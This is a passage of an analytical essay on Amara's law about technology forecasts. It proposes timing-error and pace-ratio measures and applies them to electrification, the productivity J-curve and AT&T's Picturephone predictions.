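# Amara's law and how to score forecasts that were right about direction but wrong about timing

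## What Amara's law says and where it comes from

Amara's law is the observation that we tend to "overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" but expect too small an effect in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara (1925–2007), an American engineer who became president of the Institute for the Future in 1970. The institute is a non-profit research group in Menlo Park, California, that helps companies and governments think about the long term. The law is almost a proverb among technologists, and the economist Shane Greenstein devoted a column to it, Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026).

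People quote Amara's law as a warning against excitement while a new technology fills the news. Once the excitement has died down and little has changed, they quote it as a reason for patience, and often to defend the forecasters on the grounds that the technology was real and only the date was wrong. Many past forecasts described a coming change correctly but expected it decades too soon. Whether the law excuses them depends on its exact wording, which is less about dates than most people who quote it think.

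### An old saying with a late name

The saying is older than Amara's version. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the American computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider cited "a modern maxim" that people tend to "overestimate what can be done in one year" and underestimate "what can be done in five or ten years", so the idea was already in circulation. *Amara's Law*, a post on the curiosities website Futility Closet, presents the passage alongside Amara's sentence.

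Amara could easily have heard it too. *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), a colleague's obituary on Boing Boing, says he joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1952, worked there on ERMA, an early computer for banks, and later helped Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, with the proposals that led to Engelbart's laboratory. Licklider had run the Pentagon office that funded some of Engelbart's work. The link is circumstantial, but the field of interactive computing was small in the 1960s.

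Amara's own version is usually dated to 1978, but rarely with a source document. Futility Closet names no document, and the obituary quotes the sentence with neither date nor source. One possible source is "Planning, Futures, and the Skeptics", a January 1978 paper by Amara listed in the archive of the Institute for the Future. The entry has little more than a title and keywords, and the keywords don't show what the paper covers, because the same ones, including "automobile insurance", are listed for an April 1977 paper on corporations and an article by two colleagues on futurology in education. Amara also addressed the American Vocational Association in December 1978, and wrote that year about voluntary work and computer modelling. The sentence could be in any of these or in none. The dates of his reports are also uncertain. *Toward understanding the social impact of computers* (1974) is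 dated 1974 in a library catalogue but 1978 in another bibliography.

The best evidence of the law's origin is a recollection by Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked under Amara for well over a decade from 1984. *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, by the science writer Matt Ridley, includes a note from Saffo about it. Saffo believes Amara first stated the idea long before they met, and guesses that it first appeared "buried in a report" from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. The only written record he can vouch for is in his own research journals from the mid-1980s, which he does not count as publication. His memory for dates is imprecise (he places Amara's death in the early 2000s, but Amara died on the last day of 2007), but his note gives no reason to prefer 1978 over any other year. If the report dates from the 1960s, the Institute's archive is the wrong place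 to look, because Amara was still at Stanford Research Institute.

According to Saffo, Amara did not name the law after himself, was a little uncomfortable when others did, and regarded it as a rule of thumb about something obvious. Saffo adds that vaguer forms go back to the early 1900s, and that the idea has been a fixture in the study of how innovations spread since at least the early 1960s, when the sociologist Everett Rogers published *Diffusion of Innovations*. He credits Amara with stating it crisply and tying it to business forecasting. He mentions no study or count of forecasts behind it, so the law has only the authority of an experienced forecaster's impression.

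Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave another well-known wording in the afterword to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*. He wrote that people expect too much of the next two years and "underestimate what will happen in ten". WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, credits Gates with this wording and notes that similar phrases go back to the 1960s.

The versions differ in subject and in where the long run begins, though people treat them as interchangeable. Licklider's maxim is about what people can get done, Gates's is about what will happen, and Amara's is about the effect of a technology. For Licklider and Gates, ten years is already the long run, over which people expect too little. Ridley puts the changeover at about fifteen years, so on his version people still expect too much at ten. A ten-year forecast that turns out too optimistic therefore counts for the law on Ridley's reading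 and against it on Gates's. Ten years was a familiar span for Amara, who established the Institute's regular Ten-Year Forecast. His own sentence has no numbers, so it fits either outcome, which probably helps explain why it has lasted.

### Two claims in one sentence

Amara's law compares the effect people expect a technology to have by a given date with the effect it actually has. The short-run claim is that the expected effect is larger than the real one at dates soon after the forecast. The long-run claim is that the real effect is larger at distant dates. Either claim can hold without the other. A technology that people hype but that never has much effect fits only the short-run claim, while one that hardly anybody notices at first but that later becomes widespread fits only the long-run claim. For both claims to hold, the real effect must start below the expected effect and later overtake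 it.

Greenstein warns against treating the law's two halves separately. He thinks both errors arise because technologists neglect the economic system around a technology, so they miss both the frictions that slow adoption and the accumulation that later magnifies it. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2008), Saffo offered a different single cause, that people expect change in a straight line while new technologies follow S-shaped curves. Either may be right, but a shared cause would only explain why the two errors occur together, and is not evidence that they do. Testing that requires collecting forecasts and comparing them with what happened. The collection has to include technologies that failed, since those could disprove the long-run claim.

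The phrase "the long run" is also ambiguous. The underestimate could be made at the beginning, by a person who looks far ahead and expects too little, or later, by cynics who watched the first decade disappoint and concluded that the whole thing was hype. Ridley describes the later mistake in his column when he writes that the law traps people into foolish remarks after the early hype subsides. These are different errors, quite possibly made by different people, though Amara's "we" covers both. For example, a sceptic ten years after an invention may be badly wrong about the next five years, even if a visionary was right about the distant future on the day of the invention.

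### The size of an effect and the date of an event

Amara's law is about how large an effect is at a given date. Most forecasters instead fix a size, often without saying so, and predict when the effect will reach it. Greenstein switches from size to timing within his column, beginning with an overestimated impact and ending with a result that is "not failure, just a delay due to friction". This is legitimate only if someone has stated how large the effect must be to count as having happened.

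In lines from 1791 that Ridley quotes, the English physician and poet Erasmus Darwin wrote that steam would soon "drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car" and carry a flying chariot through the air. Steamboats and steam railways came, but steam-powered flight never amounted to much. We can't work out how early Darwin was, because he set no threshold for any of the three and his only date was "soon".

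A usable forecast needs a threshold and a year. The arrival of a technology is the first year in which it meets a stated threshold, such as "half of adults use it". Suppose that in 1960 somebody forecasts that half of all homes will own a certain device by 1970, and that ownership first reaches half in 2000. The forecast horizon, meaning the years between making a forecast and the date it names, is ten years. The device took forty. Two measures describe the miss:

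signed timing error = arrival year − forecast year = 2000 − 1970 = +30 years

pace ratio = years forecast ÷ years taken = 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25

The "forecast year" is the year the forecaster named, 1970, not the year the forecast was made. A positive error means the forecast was too early, and a pace ratio below 1 means events moved more slowly than forecast. In this case they moved at a quarter of the expected speed.

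Both numbers are useful because the forecast with the smaller error in years can have the worse pace ratio. Someone who in 1900 predicted an event for 2000 that came in 2030 would also have an error of +30 years, but a much better pace ratio of 100 ÷ 130, or about 0.77. Someone who promised a product in one year and delivered it in four would have an error of only +3 years, but a ratio of 0.25, the same as the forecaster of 1960. The error in years is what matters to people waiting for the event, while the ratio is a better guide to how well the forecaster understood the speed of the process.

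Until the forecast event happens, the timing error and pace ratio can only be bounded. At the end of 1990, the household device was still in fewer than half of homes, so the error would be more than +20 years and the pace ratio less than 10 ÷ 30, or a third. Each further year without arrival makes both worse. If the device had never reached that level, there would have been no timing error, and the forecast would have been wrong about the outcome itself.

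The forecaster of 1960 made a point forecast, which names a single date or value. A more careful forecaster might have given a date distribution, which spreads probability over the possible arrival years and leaves some for "never": say, a 20% chance of arrival by 1970, 50% by 1985, 85% by 2010, and 10% that it never comes. Amara would have been familiar with this kind of forecast, since the keywords for "Probing the Future", his 1976 report for the Institute, include "probability distribution". We can still calculate an error of +15 years from the distribution's middle date, 1985, but that discards most of the forecast, including the 20% chance of arrival by 1970 and the 10% chance of "never".

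We can use these terms to see how much of Amara's law a forecast that was right but early can support. In an invented example, two forecasters in 1960 both say "half of homes by 1970". One expects ownership to keep climbing to 95%, while the other considers the device a luxury and expects ownership to level off at 60%.

| Year | Expected share, if it climbs to 95% | Expected share, if it levels off at 60% | Actual share |
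|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 1980 | 75% | 60% | 8% |
| 1990 | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| 2000 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 2010 | 95% | 60% | 80% |
| 2020 | 95% | 60% | 95% |

The two point forecasts are identical, with the same error of +30 years and the same pace ratio of 0.25, so the date alone can't distinguish them. Both forecasters overestimated the effect in every year from 1970 to 1999, as Amara's law predicts for the short run. The forecaster who expected 95% was still 15 points too high in 2010, was exactly right in 2020, and never expected too little. The forecaster who expected a luxury was 20 points too low in 2010 and 35 points too low in 2020. Only this second record fits Amara's law.

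A date that is too early overstates the effect from that date until arrival, but gives no information about the years after arrival. A forecast that was right about direction but too early therefore illustrates only the short-run claim. The long-run claim, expressed in dates, would mean that forecasters named years that were too late, giving negative errors and pace ratios above 1. A person who in 1960 had named 2040 for the same device would have an error of −40 years and a pace ratio of 80 ÷ 40, or 2. If Amara was right about both halves, errors should be mostly positive for forecasts with short horizons and mostly negative for those with long horizons, which can be checked against old predictions.

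This weakens the law as a defence of early forecasts, because the defence relies on the long-run claim, that the effect will be bigger than expected, while the miss is evidence only for the short-run claim. The 1960 forecast still had some value. The forecaster said that half of all homes would own the device, and they did, whereas a rival who said "never" was wrong. But from 1970 to 1999 the rival would have given better answers about whether half of homes had one yet, and a manufacturer who built a factory to meet the demand forecast for 1970 could have gone bankrupt even though the device did eventually reach half of homes. How much is a forecast worth when it names the right change but misses the date by decades?

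## Why early expectations run too high and late ones too low

How much credit an early forecast deserves depends partly on why it was early. Economists and psychologists have suggested several causes, but most explain only one half of Amara's law, either the short-run overestimate or the long-run underestimate. A simple model of adoption helps show which one each cause explains.

### A straight line against an S-curve

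New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain who don't have them. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve. Suppose that the percentage of homes owning a device t years after its launch is

A(t) = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.3(t − 20)))

Here 100 is the ceiling, 20 is the year ownership reaches half the ceiling, and 0.3 sets the speed. While ownership is small, the curve is almost exponential, rising by about 35% a year and doubling every 2.3 years. Suppose the public expects a straight line from zero, gaining 2.5 percentage points a year. The last column of the table gives a different expectation, the actual S-curve shifted ten years earlier.

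| Year | Actual ownership | Straight-line expectation | Right shape, ten years too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 12.5% | 18% |
| 10 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 15 | 18% | 37.5% | 82% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 25 | 82% | 62.5% | 99% |
| 30 | 95% | 75% | almost 100% |

Expecting straight-line growth produces both halves of the law. In year 10 the public expects five times the real ownership, in year 20 the expectation is correct, and by year 25 it is about 20 points too low. The public expects ownership to reach 10% in year 4 and 90% in year 36, but it reaches 10% almost nine years later than expected and 90% almost nine years sooner. A forecaster who expects straight-line growth will therefore give dates that are too early, too late or exactly right, depending on the threshold someone asks about.

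The steeper the expectation, the later it crosses the real curve. If the public expects 1 point a year, the lines cross at about year 14; at 2 points they cross at about year 18, and at 3 points just after year 22. Above roughly 3.3 points a year, the expectation stays above the real curve all the way up, and the second half of the law no longer holds. Ridley's changeover at fifteen years would fit a public that expects about 1.2 points a year. For people to underestimate the next ten years, as Gates said they do, either they would have to expect less than half a point a year from this device, which is too little to count as hype, or the device would have to spread much faster.

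The expectation in the last column is wrong only in being too early, so it never crosses the real curve and shows only the law's short-run claim. To show the long-run claim as well, the expected curve must also be too flat, which is why Saffo's straight line can cover both. His explanation leaves out why the line would start out so steep.

### Frictions

Greenstein argues in his Digitopoly column that early expectations run too high because engineers forecast demand from inside a laboratory, where the problem is well defined and everyone wants the product to work. Outside the laboratory, the product has to get past purchasing departments, compatibility checks, training and staff with settled routines. Designers also learn late what customers want. VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays, won dentists over only after it learned that they liked coloured overlays, which they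 could show to patients reluctant to have a filling.

His longer example is digital music. MP3 compression had solved the technical problem of sending songs over a network, and the file-sharing service Napster had shown that people wanted to get music that way. But the industry had no suitable licences or payment systems, and the record companies had little reason to create them. Progress came when the patent holders of a newer audio format, AAC, pooled their rights so that manufacturers could license them on standard terms. Apple built the iPod and iTunes on AAC, and subscription streaming followed.

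Friction delays the curve. A forecaster who ignores it but gets everything else right produces the last column of the table, so friction explains only the short-run claim. Greenstein explains the long-run claim by accumulation: thousands of firms try things, copy what works and build on each other's products, and nobody can foresee the combined result. He points out that an observer of the Napster lawsuits could reasonably have decided that the technology's impact had been exaggerated, just before the industry rebuilt itself around it. This plausibly explains how sceptics come to expect too little. But Greenstein chose cases whose endings he knew and compares no dated forecasts with outcomes, so his column doesn't show how often this happens.

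### The electric motor

The economist Paul David used electrification in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. According to his figures, cited in the Faster, Please newsletter post *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the twentieth century, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. By 1940, 78.7% of occupied homes had electric light, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Factories electrified faster, with motors supplying just over half of their power in 1919 and about 78% in 1929.

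Suppose someone in 1884, around the time factories first used motors, had drawn a straight line that correctly reached 50% in 1919. The line would have given 23% for 1900, when the real share was under 5%, and 64% for 1929, when the real share was much higher. Even a forecaster who got the halfway date right would have expected too much before it and too little after it.

The delay came mostly from the buildings. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes steam-powered factories in which one engine turned iron shafts hung from the ceiling along each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first electric motors just replaced the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through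 the old shafts. Owners later gave each group of machines its own motor with a short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor.

That last step, which engineers called unit drive, let owners remove the shafts. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey buildings, place machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that the change took so long because replacing old plants that still worked didn't pay. Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after 1914–17, and the good investment climate of the 1920s made new factories worthwhile.

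The productivity gains came later than the electric motors. David and Wright measure total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Anyone who expected the gains to come with the motors would have been too early by decades, which is the short-run error Amara's law describes. But electricity was not the only cause of the growth in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher in real terms than a decade earlier. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labour market reinforced each other.

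The claim that long-run expectations run too low needs evidence of what people expected, and Devine has a little. In 1891 an engineer, Louis Bell, recommended electricity as a "convenient means of transferring power from one point to another". This was the common view in the early 1890s, when few manufacturers saw that electricity could also change the layout inside the factory, where much of the later gain came from. Bell gave no figure for the 1920s in his lecture, so we can't calculate an error, but someone who thought of the motor as a better steam engine would probably have expected too little.

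### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort the statistics by which people judge a technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the standard method of growth accounting:

growth in output = (capital's share × growth in capital) + (labour's share × growth in labour) + growth in productivity

Statisticians measure every term except the last, which they calculate as the remainder. But a firm adopting a major new technology also spends heavily on training staff and redesigning its processes, and the accounts mostly don't count the results as capital or as output.

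Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It sets ten of them to redesign its work around new machines, and output falls to 90. Measured output per worker drops by 10%, although the ten are making something valuable. Later all 100 go back to production and make 120 units a year with the new process. Measured output per worker jumps by a third, but part of the jump is a return on the redesign, which nobody had counted as an investment. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high afterwards, and the error plotted over time is shaped like a J.

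In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) applied the method to American data. Adjusting for the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software raised the level of productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. Someone who judges a technology by the official figures will underestimate what it did in its early years, and may then expect too little of the later ones. This helps explain why early expectations run too high and later ones too low, though some of the early disappointment would come from an error in the data, not in the forecast.

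People can also use the J-curve to excuse technologies that will never raise productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had AI mainly in mind, acknowledge the rival explanation that the promise of recent technology is unfounded. During the dip, a technology that will soon raise productivity and one that never will can produce the same productivity figures. To tell them apart, Brynjolfsson and colleagues look at the stock market, on the theory that investors value the training and redesign that the accounts leave out. This method depends on how well investors judge the technology, and they can overestimate it too.

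### Builders, onlookers and promoters

Some forecasts are early because the people who make them are also doing the work. People who commit the planning fallacy believe their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the students who finished took an average of 55.5 days, a pace ratio of 0.61. Their estimates for the case where everything went as badly as it could averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date.

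Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77, so the forecasts were useful for ranking the projects even though the dates were inaccurate. In another experiment, students thought aloud as they made a prediction. About three-quarters of their thoughts were about the task ahead, and only 7% were about how earlier tasks had gone.

Onlookers made the opposite mistake. In the last experiment, students expected to finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days on average but took 6.8, while other students who read about them guessed 8.5. The pace ratio was 0.81 for the students doing the work and 1.25 for the onlookers. If technology works the same way, engineers will name dates that are too early and outsiders may name dates that are too late. But an assignment due within two weeks differs greatly from a technology that takes decades, and the wait until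 half of homes own a product continues after the product is finished. At most, the planning fallacy explains why the people who build a technology expect too much of it in the short run.

Promoters may also be optimistic on purpose. Buehler and colleagues note that advocates of large public projects may understate the time and cost to win approval. They cite the Sydney Opera House, which planners in 1957 expected to open in 1963 but which opened in 1973, though that case doesn't show whether anyone was insincere. The students in their own studies apparently were sincere, since they were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their predictions. A company with a product to sell, as AT&T had in its Picturephone, has a stronger motive to exaggerate. It gains from promising something soon but very little from a bold claim about thirty years ahead, so its incentives should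 inflate short-run expectations without affecting long-run ones. A published date is therefore poor evidence of a bias in judgement, because it may not be what the forecaster believed.

### Underestimated compounding

Most people underestimate exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day, and asked how many it would have in 30 days. The answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000, and 90% of the students guessed too low. Another group was told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and its median guess was 256,000. Most students in both groups expected the other participants to guess too low, so they knew about the bias but still showed it. In a representative American sample, Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth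 Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* classed about a third of people as fully biased on compound growth.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe the error with a formula. If a quantity grows as e^(bx), people continue the series as if it were α·e^(βbx), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2, so they typically expect growth at less than a fifth of the true rate. For the device in the table, someone with a β of 0.2 who sees 5% ownership in year 10 would expect about 9% in year 20, when the real figure is 50%. Their forecast is too low at every later date, which fits the long-run half of Amara's law but contradicts the short-run half.

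One experiment found both errors together. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes asking Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two. This is Amara's pattern on a small scale, but the participants were looking back over a week of heavy news coverage, so they probably had some idea of the total to work backwards from. A forecaster at the start of a technology has no such total, so something else has to cause the high starting expectation, such as a promoter's promise or an engineer's neglect of friction. Once the early years disappoint, the public's difficulty with compounding can then make expectations too low.

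### When the infrastructure is already in place

Most of these causes apply only when something has to be built or rebuilt before a technology can spread, so they don't apply to an app that runs on phones and networks people already have. Suppose such an app follows the same S-curve as the device in the table but five times as fast, reaching 5% in year 2, half in year 4 and 95% in year 6. If the public still expects 2.5 points a year, actual adoption overtakes expectations just after year 2 instead of in year 20, and in year 4 the public expects 10% when the real figure is 50%.

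For such a technology, a forecaster who has learned from the electric motor to allow decades for friction and reorganisation will name a year that is too late, which is a negative timing error even at a short horizon. Underestimating compounding also makes forecasts too late, especially when growth is fast. When Schonger and Sele gave a daily growth rate of 9%, the median guess was about 40% of the true figure, but at 26% it was under 2%. The planning fallacy and promoters' incentives still make launch dates too early.

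Even when people adopt a technology quickly, firms still need to reorganise around it. An app may be on every employee's phone within a few years while the firm still follows procedures designed without it, much as the Taftville looms ran on electricity through shafts installed for steam power. The same forecaster can therefore predict too late a date for widespread use and too early a date for productivity gains.

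## Videophones: a forecast decades early

The American telephone company AT&T and its research arm, Bell Labs, promoted the videophone for more than half a century. Some of their forecasts named dates, and a few gave sales figures, so we can check them against what happened. The vaguer forecasts were right about direction and wrong only about timing, because video calls are now ordinary, but AT&T's most precise forecasts never came true.

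### From a demonstration to a product

On 7 April 1927 Bell Labs sent live pictures of Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, from Washington to an audience in New York, but he could not see them. Bell Labs first showed the press a two-way system on 9 April 1930, linking booths in two Manhattan buildings. In his foreword to *The Picturephone System* (1971), a special issue of the Bell System's technical journal, Jack Baird conceded that this demonstration came long before engineers developed the technology to make the idea practical, mainly in the 1960s. Baird expected video to become a normal way to talk, but he gave no date.

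In 1964 AT&T let visitors to the New York World's Fair try its new Picturephone. They found the equipment too bulky, the controls unfriendly and the picture too small, according to the Early Television Foundation's *Bell Systems Picturephones*. That year AT&T also opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27.

The forecasts with specific dates came a few years later. In 1968 AT&T's chairman, H.I. Romnes, told the *New York Times* that Picturephone service would be "in very considerable use within less than ten years", as reproduced in Gizmodo's *Face-to-Face Telephones on the Way (New York Times, 1968)*. Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Labs, wrote in *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of the Bell Labs magazine, that over the previous fifty years the telephone had overtaken letters and telegrams as the most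 common way to communicate over distances. He predicted that the Picturephone would "similarly displace today's means of communication" before the turn of the century. He also expected it to reduce the need for crowded cities.

Bell Labs had scheduled commercial service for mid-1970, and AT&T launched it in Pittsburgh on 1 July 1970. It started with 38 sets at eight companies, and a single line cost $160 a month, according to the online archive Historic Pittsburgh. Company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. The news site Digital Trends gives a lower forecast for 1975, 50,000 sets in 25 cities, but the same million for 1980.

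The number of sets in use peaked at 453 in early 1973, less than 1% of even the lower forecast for 1975. Pittsburgh had five left by 1974. AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationwide in 1973, having already conceded that "general residential use" would probably have to wait until the 1990s. It had spent about half a billion dollars on videophone research and development since the 1950s, according to the technology site Engadget, or more than $1 million for every set in use at the peak.

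### Why so few people leased one

A videophone is worth little until the people its owner wants to call have one too. Suppose a manager regularly calls 50 people, and seeing each of them is worth an extra $10 a month. At $160 a month, the set is worth leasing only if at least 16 of the 50 already have one. If three do, the manager declines, as does everyone else in the same position, and the number stays at three. If 20 do, the manager signs up, which makes a set more attractive to the next person. A service like this can fail even if everyone would be glad to have it once it was common.

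Bell Labs expected large corporations to adopt the Picturephone first, because executives in their different offices already needed to talk to each other. Bell Labs tested the idea in 1969 with 41 sets in the Pittsburgh and New York offices of Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer, and reported that users were enthusiastic. But AT&T launched the commercial service without long-distance calls, so a company couldn't use it to link offices in different cities. Westinghouse leased 12 sets, which still made it the largest customer.

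Long-distance video was expensive because it took up so much capacity. On one of the cable systems AT&T planned to use, two Picturephone signals would replace a block of 600 voice channels, so each video call would take the place of 300 ordinary ones. Even a local call needed two extra pairs of wires, with equipment about every mile to restore the signal.

A. Michael Noll, who had worked at AT&T, concluded in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that most businesses and households "simply had little need" for face-to-face calls. He did not blame cost or technology for the Picturephone's failure. He thought the picture made calls worse for some users. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes his account of what audiences at his lectures told him about video calls. Some people wanted to see the other person, very few wanted to be seen, and several said they would pay extra not to have video. He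 also thought that once senior managers had committed to a product, their market researchers reported only good news.

A show of hands at a lecture is weak evidence, but AT&T had found something similar in its own tests. Users let a videophone ring 11 times on average before answering, while they fixed their hair and straightened their desks. AT&T also cut the monthly charge to $75, with little effect. This seems to support Noll's view that cost was not the problem, but it doesn't settle the question, because a lack of other users would have left the cheaper service with almost no customers, just as a lack of interest would. At $75, the manager in the example would still need eight of the 50 contacts to have a set, which was very unlikely with a few hundred sets in the country.

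The historian Kenneth Lipartito thought the failure of one product did not discredit the larger project it belonged to. In *Picturephone and the information age* (2003), he considered what a failure means as well as what causes it, and set the Picturephone among wider expectations of the 1960s. According to a reader's summary, *Picturephones, were they true* (2003), these included the Carnegie Commission's prediction that universities would teach through information technology. Lipartito wrote that when a bold project fails, "others continue along the same road" (quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure*). By contrast, Noll, who called the videophone "a flop that won't die" in a 1992 headline, attributed its failure to a lack of demand for the idea itself, so he saw each new version as the same mistake again.

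Bell Labs' plans partly support Lipartito. Users could connect a Picturephone to a computer and read the results on the screen, or show a document by flipping a mirror in front of the camera. Engineers were testing conference calls that switched the picture to whoever was speaking, and looking for ways to transmit only the parts of an image that had changed. All of these have close equivalents in today's video calls.

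### Calls without a videophone

In 1986 the industry still disagreed about when picture phones would catch on. In the Los Angeles Times article *Service Costly, Transmitted Image Far From Perfect* (1986), one analyst said they were "poised for a boom", and another correctly said the market was at least ten years away. A new system with five desktop sets cost $150,000.

AT&T tried again in 1992 with the VideoPhone 2500, which sent colour video over an ordinary telephone line at the price of a normal call. This removed the old network cost, but the picture was poor, with at most ten frames a second and only two at the sharpest setting. *The Videophone* (Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, 1992), an assessment written that spring, reports a price of $1,499 and cites a market survey in which 34% of Americans were interested in owning a videophone, but not for more than $225. AT&T sold only about 30,000,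 mostly abroad.

Ackerman and colleagues also sent questions to mailing lists read by computing and telecommunications specialists and received 15 replies. Nearly half expected "video workstations", which combined a computer, a telephone and a television, to become more common than videophones within ten years. Neither became common that soon, but these respondents were right that people would use a general-purpose device. They were wrong to think that video compression had almost reached its limit, since better compression was one of the main things that later made cheap video calls possible.

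Kraut and Fish (1995), in *Prospects for video telephony*, wrote that Noll "overstates the case". They pointed to recent trials in which people had kept using video phones, and predicted that households would use video mainly for routine social calls. Their prediction described later use well. Skype, an internet calling service, added free video calls in 2006. Apple introduced FaceTime video calls with the iPhone 4 in mid-2010. Knight (2020), in *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago*, describes this as one of the first successful large-scale rollouts.

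AT&T had tried to sell video calling as a separate set with a monthly line, but it eventually spread as a free extra on phones and laptops. This solved the problem of needing other users, because people bought those devices for other reasons and got a camera with them. In the example, the manager's $160 falls to zero, so video is worth having as soon as one contact has it.

Zoom, a video meeting service, counted about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020. The technology barely changed in those four months, but the pandemic closed offices and schools. Noll was right that a lack of need limited the use of video, but he treated that lack as fixed, when it depended on whether people could easily meet in person. Use could grow this fast only because most people already owned the equipment.

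### One forecast, three arrival years

AT&T forecast how many subscribers its own videophone service would have. The service never reached 100,000, so the forecasts were wrong about the outcome rather than the timing. To call AT&T right but early, we have to replace its threshold with a looser one, such as "people make video calls". For AT&T's shareholders, there was a large difference between people subscribing to its service and people making video calls by any means. According to the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography, free internet calls are a primary factor in the decline of the international telephone market.

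Romnes's forecast is easier to defend because "very considerable use" has no clear threshold. He spoke in 1968 and allowed ten years, so the forecast year is 1978. We can measure the forecast against three possible thresholds.

The easiest test of arrival is the first paid service. Romnes specified calls between people over a switched network, which rules out the booths that the German post office opened in 1936 and AT&T's public booths of 1964. The arrival year is therefore 1970.

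A stricter threshold is a working product that most homes could afford. The 1992 survey suggests a price limit of $225, or about $320 in 2006 prices. Skype's free video calls make 2006 a reasonable date, since a household that already had a computer and broadband needed only a cheap webcam. Including the price of the computer would make the date later.

The third is use by half of adults. The Pew Research Center found in 2010 that 19% of American adults had tried video calling, and in 2021 that 81% had made video calls since the pandemic began. A straight line between the two surveys reaches 50% around 2016. This date is rough and may be too early, because the pandemic raised the second figure.

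| Threshold | Arrival year | Signed timing error | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid service on a switched network | 1970 | −8 years | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |
| Working product most homes could afford | about 2006 | +28 years | 10 ÷ 38 = 0.26 |
| Half of adults have made a video call | about 2016 | +38 years | 10 ÷ 48 = 0.21 |

The same forecast is eight years too late or 38 years too early, depending on the threshold. Uncertainty about the arrival year matters much less. The pace ratio would be 0.23 if half of adults had made a video call by 2011, and 0.19 if this took until 2021. People can therefore defend or attack Romnes by choosing what "considerable" means, unless the forecaster fixes the threshold when making the forecast.

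Molnar gave a rough threshold when he predicted that video would displace the telephone as the telephone had displaced the letter. People still use voice calls and written messages constantly, so as of late 2026 his error is more than +26 years and his pace ratio is below 31 ÷ 57, or 0.54. If the threshold is only that half of adults have made a video call, he was 16 years early, with a ratio of 31 ÷ 47, or 0.66. Romnes, who worked for the same company and spoke within about a year of him, did much worse on that threshold, with a ratio of 0.21.

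Molnar's case counts against the long-run half of Amara's law. He was forecasting 31 years ahead, well past the point where Gates and Ridley would both expect people to predict too little, yet he predicted too much. The underestimates came later, after the product had failed. In 1992 Noll saw no evidence of widespread demand. Some time after 2000, Invention & Technology compared simulating eye contact by video to making bacon out of tofu, and called the Picturephone "an elaborate solution in search of a problem".

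## The internet: forecasts of the networked home and the online shop

In 1970 the Institute for the Future surveyed experts about the services that two-way communication lines might bring into the home. AT&T, which was launching its Picturephone in Pittsburgh that summer, paid about $250,000 for the study. The engineer Paul Baran ran it with a colleague. At the RAND Corporation in the early 1960s, he had devised packet switching, the method of sending data in small blocks that the internet later adopted.

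### Baran's thirty services

Baran used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. His panel estimated the market for 30 services. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979) reproduces the list, which includes a store catalogue that shows goods on request with their price and delivery time, grocery ordering, banking, restaurant menus with reservations, a film library, and a newspaper that the reader has arranged in advance. Managers would do routine work at home over a video link. Most of these services are now ordinary, but the forecast was often wrong about the equipment. Letters were to travel between home fax machines, and a remote secretary would type up dictation.

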